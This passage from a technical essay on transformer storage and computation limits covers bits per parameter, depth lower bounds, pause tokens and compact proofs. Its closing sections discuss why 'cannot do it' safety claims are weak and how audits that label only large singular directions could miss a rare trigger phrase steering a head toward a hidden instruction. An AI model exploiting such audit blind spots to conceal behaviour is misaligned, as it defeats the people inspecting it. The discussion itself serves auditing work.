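The measurements are still a useful record of what these models did. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% with written reasoning alone and 76% to 94% with access to an exact solver. The solver also finds the sequence of swaps, so this gap reflects planning as well as state tracking. Telling the models the right number of steps raised their accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points.

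These results do not isolate the effect of head dimension. All four models behind the width trend have heads of dimension 128, and a formula based on parameter count fits them at least as well. The researchers also measured how attention spreads out as the reasoning gets longer. They calculated that this spreading accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors, and they did not measure the mechanism that would have to explain the rest.

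Their main evidence for an architectural ceiling is a fine-tuning experiment in which training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions improved its accuracy on deep puzzles by only 0.9 points. But the experiment used one small model and a modest amount of data, and the researchers accept that they can't tell whether the small gain reflects a lack of capacity or a lack of examples. All twelve models also date from 2024 or 2025, so the range of 19 to 31 steps may not apply to current ones.

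### The bits in all the weights

The total number of bits in a model's weights does limit how much it can store. The counting argument used earlier for query and key weights applies to all the weights together, whatever the architecture. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters. At 16 bits each, they hold about 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. There are therefore 300-megabyte files that the model could not reproduce from memory however it was trained, and a file chosen at random would almost certainly be one of them.

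Trained models store much less than 16 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage with made-up biographies. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which together with a pronoun take about 48 bits to specify. The researchers used each model's prediction errors to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored. With enough training, this minimum was about 2 bits per parameter for a wide range of model sizes and shapes. At this rate, GPT-2 small could hold around five million such biographies.

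Models without any MLP layers also came close to 2 bits per parameter, so attention weights and embeddings can store facts about as efficiently as MLPs. If every part of a model stored 2 bits per parameter, one GPT-2 head would hold about 390,000 bits in its four weight matrices. Allen-Zhu and Li could round the trained weights to 8 bits without losing any facts, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced storage to 0.7 bits per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was useless, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text. Marking the useful text with a special token raised this to half.

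In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. A sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes 704 bits to write down. A model that has memorised the sequence predicts it better, so a compression program that uses the model's predictions needs fewer bits. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorised. As the researchers added sequences, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

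Storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits were not used for storage. Morris and colleagues note that they measure a lower bound on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the best weights. The same is true of every experiment that measures capacity by training a model. The number of bits in the weights sets the proven maximum, and the measurements show how much of it training has used.

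Results from 2026 vary with the task and the training method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) finds at least 2.00 bits per adapter parameter on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies an existing model.

Basareh and colleagues found that the model width needed to memorise a set of facts grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. Each new entity in their data also added an embedding vector, so the slow growth in width did not mean that the models stored far more bits per parameter. With the embeddings included in the parameter count, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the larger datasets.

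The embeddings' role is clearest when the number of facts stays fixed. A width of 6 was enough to store 9,216 facts about 9,216 entities, but storing the same number of facts about only 144 entities required a width of about 46, because the embedding table had far fewer rows. The storage rate changed little, from about 2.2 to 1.8 bits per parameter, while the width grew almost eightfold.

### Storage and skill

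A model can have a skill even if it can't memorise all the correct answers, because a description of the skill can be much shorter than the list of answers. For example, there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so no model could store a table of their sums, but the rule for adding with carries is only a few lines long and covers every pair. To show that a model lacks room for a skill, one would have to show that every way of carrying it out takes more bits than the weights hold, and for most skills nobody knows which way takes the fewest bits.

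Limited storage may help a model learn general rules. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, predictions on new text began to improve only once the training data exceeded the model's capacity. One explanation they mention is that a model has to use what the examples have in common when it can't store each one separately.

Looped models separate storage from computation more directly, because they pass each token through the same layers several times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compares models with one and four loops on made-up biographies. Both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so the extra loops added no storage. But in a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, going from one loop to four raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, from 41 to 67.

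Part of this gain reflects the model's training for four loops, which probably makes its score after one loop lower than that of a model built for a single pass. Comparisons with other models avoid this problem. A looped model with 2.6 billion parameters scored 55.7 on the harder test MMLU-Pro, while Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored 53.7. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites earlier work in which looping likewise helped more with reasoning than with memorisation.

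Factual knowledge and other abilities have also developed differently over time. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, many about obscure researchers and institutions. Among 93 open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. After accounting for size, newer models knew hardly more than older ones, with accuracy rising by a statistically insignificant 0.13 percentage points a month.

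Other abilities have improved much faster than factual recall at a given model size. Li cites an estimate that the number of parameters needed for a given level of general capability halves about every 3.5 months. If factual recall had followed the same trend, accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points a month. The test can estimate a model's size only to within about a factor of three. Even so, its results suggest that parameter count predicts how many obscure facts a model knows much better than it predicts how well the model reasons.

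### More layers and more tokens

The sharpest limits on what attention can compute, rather than store, apply to a single layer, and most of them weaken or disappear in a complete model. Adding an MLP after the heads removes the limit on parity, and adding a second layer makes two-step lookups easy. Limits for deeper models are much harder to prove. As of February 2026, Chakrabarti and colleagues knew of only one that did not depend on an unproven conjecture.

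Chen, Peng and Wu prove this limit in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* using a chain of L lookups. The prompt contains L tables, then a starting item and finally a query. Each lookup after the first needs both the previous answer and a different part of the query. In a standard language model, the computation at each token can't use later tokens. Because the query comes last, the model can't compute the later lookups at the table tokens.

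The theorem states that a model with L layers can't solve this task for all inputs if

H · d_head · p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where H is the number of heads per layer, p is the number of bits of precision and n is the length of the prompt. The proof treats each layer as a round of messages between the parts of the prompt. After every round, it finds a large set of possible tables that would all have produced the same messages so far. After L rounds, the final token still can't distinguish between tables that require different answers. One more layer is enough to solve the task with a small model.

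The condition never holds for models of realistic size. With two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06, while the left-hand side for a layer of GPT-2 small with 16-bit numbers is 12,288. The prompt would need about 10^1,047 tokens for the theorem to apply to two such layers. The theorem shows that some tasks need more depth as prompts grow without limit, but it doesn't identify any task an existing language model can't do.

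*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention. A model with L + 1 ordinary layers can solve the chain of L lookups, but a model with L − 1 ordinary layers can't, even with a huge number of linear layers added. This result requires an even stricter condition, so the limit again applies only to impossibly long prompts.

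Additional tokens can substitute for layers. If a model writes down the answer to each lookup, it can use that answer in the next step. Asked for the profession of John's mother, the model can first write her name and then look up her profession. Chen, Peng and Wu show that a single layer can solve the chain of L lookups this way in L written steps. More generally, a transformer of fixed size can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm if it can write enough intermediate steps. Some tasks provably require a minimum number of steps, which limits how short the reasoning can be but not what the model can eventually compute.

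Even meaningless tokens can help. Pause tokens are fillers, such as a row of dots, that give the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, show how these positions can imitate an electronic circuit:

1. Some pause tokens represent the circuit's logic gates, and others represent the wires between them.
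2. One attention layer copies the gates' current values to the wires.
3. The next attention layer collects the values at each gate, and the MLP computes the gate's output.

Two transformer layers can perform one layer of the circuit. With fixed precision and enough pause tokens, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every problem in AC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates. Without pause tokens, it can solve only some of these problems. If the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer with pause tokens can solve every problem in TC⁰, a larger class that also allows gates that check whether at least a set number of their inputs are ones.

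In experiments, two-layer models learned parity with pause tokens but appeared unable to learn it without them. A model's computational limit therefore depends partly on how many tokens it may use, not only on its weights. Pause tokens let the model do more work in parallel but don't add sequential steps, so they help less than written reasoning.

A model that writes no reasoning may have carried out many steps inside its layers. So even if a single attention layer can't do a task alone, the model may not need to write its steps down to do it.

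### Proofs about one trained model

Limits that hold for all possible weights are so loose partly because they ignore the weights training produced. Researchers can instead prove a bound for one particular model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) does this for small one-layer transformers without MLPs whose task was to output the largest of several numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as turning an explanation of how the model works into a program that checks the weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. It also cites later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) that follows the same approach.

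The most direct proof is to run the model on every input, of which there are about 16.8 million for four numbers from 0 to 63. An explanation of the head can make the proof much shorter. Suppose the head gives larger numbers higher scores and copies whatever it attends to. If we ignore the order of the numbers, the scores depend on a table of 4,096 entries, one for each pair of query and key. We can use this table to find the smallest difference in score between the largest number and any smaller one. If that difference is 5, the largest of four different numbers gets at least 98% of the attention. The proof must then show that the remaining 2% can't change the output.

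An even shorter proof would avoid the table. If one direction in the query-key (QK) matrix represents the size of a number, the proof can use the margins along that direction and an upper bound on the effect of the rest of the matrix.

Interference makes this last step difficult. In the random-projection head with 1,000 feature pairs, random signs keep the typical error at about 0.14, but a worst-case proof that uses only the sizes of the contributions must allow for a total error of 4.5. Such a proof guarantees nothing, even though the head may work on nearly every input.

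Gross and colleagues say the build-up of such patternless errors is a key obstacle to short proofs. They also found no way to significantly shorten the part of the proof about the value-output (OV) weights. One remedy they suggest is to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour, which would be less certain but more useful.

These proofs give a lower bound on a model's performance, but showing that a model can't do something requires an upper bound. The same kind of calculation could in principle give an upper bound for fixed weights and a specified set of inputs. Interference would cause the same problem, and the bound would no longer apply after further training.

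### Claims that a model is unable to do something

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a certain kind of harm. Head dimension can't show that a model lacks an ability. A head of dimension 64 can test more than 64 conditions, other parts of the model can store what the heads don't, and later layers can continue a computation that one layer leaves unfinished. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, models usually failed at long sequences of swaps but solved most of them once they could call a solver.

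Anyone who argues that a model cannot do a task therefore has to specify the conditions, including the input length, the number of tokens the model may write and the tools it may use. They also have to consider whether someone could change the weights. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter with 10 million parameters could add about 20 million bits of information that the original model did not contain.

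The bit budget supports some narrow claims. A model with 250 megabytes of weights can't have memorised a gigabyte of random passwords, though it could look them up if it had access to the file. The argument doesn't extend to skills such as finding flaws in software, which may take few bits to describe. For these, developers have to test what the model can do, including with written reasoning, tools and fine-tuning. A failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill, because a better prompt or more training might succeed, but it does provide evidence about that skill.

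### Audits that list directions

The naive count can also mislead researchers who inspect a model for unwanted behaviour. They might describe each head by its d_head singular-vector pairs and give each pair a single label. Together, the pairs reproduce the head's scores exactly, but the labels may leave out much of what the head does. In a GPT-2 head that tests 445 arbitrary feature pairs, 64 labels with one feature pair each would miss at least 381 of them.

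A harmful behaviour might depend on just one of these pairs, such as a rare phrase that makes the head attend to a hidden instruction. That pair would account for only about 0.2% of the sum of the squared singular values, but it would raise the score by a full point whenever both features were present. An auditor who examined only the largest singular values would probably miss it. Directions with small singular values can matter in practice, as they do in Pythia-160M.

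The texts on which a head is most active may not include examples of a behaviour that is rare in ordinary text, as with the multiple-choice head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Auditors can reduce the risk of missing such a behaviour by expanding the attention scores into many more features than the head has dimensions, and by testing the head on texts that contain rare features. They can also replace the head with their description of it and measure how much the model's output changes. Since several heads may share a behaviour, they would need to repeat this test on groups of heads.
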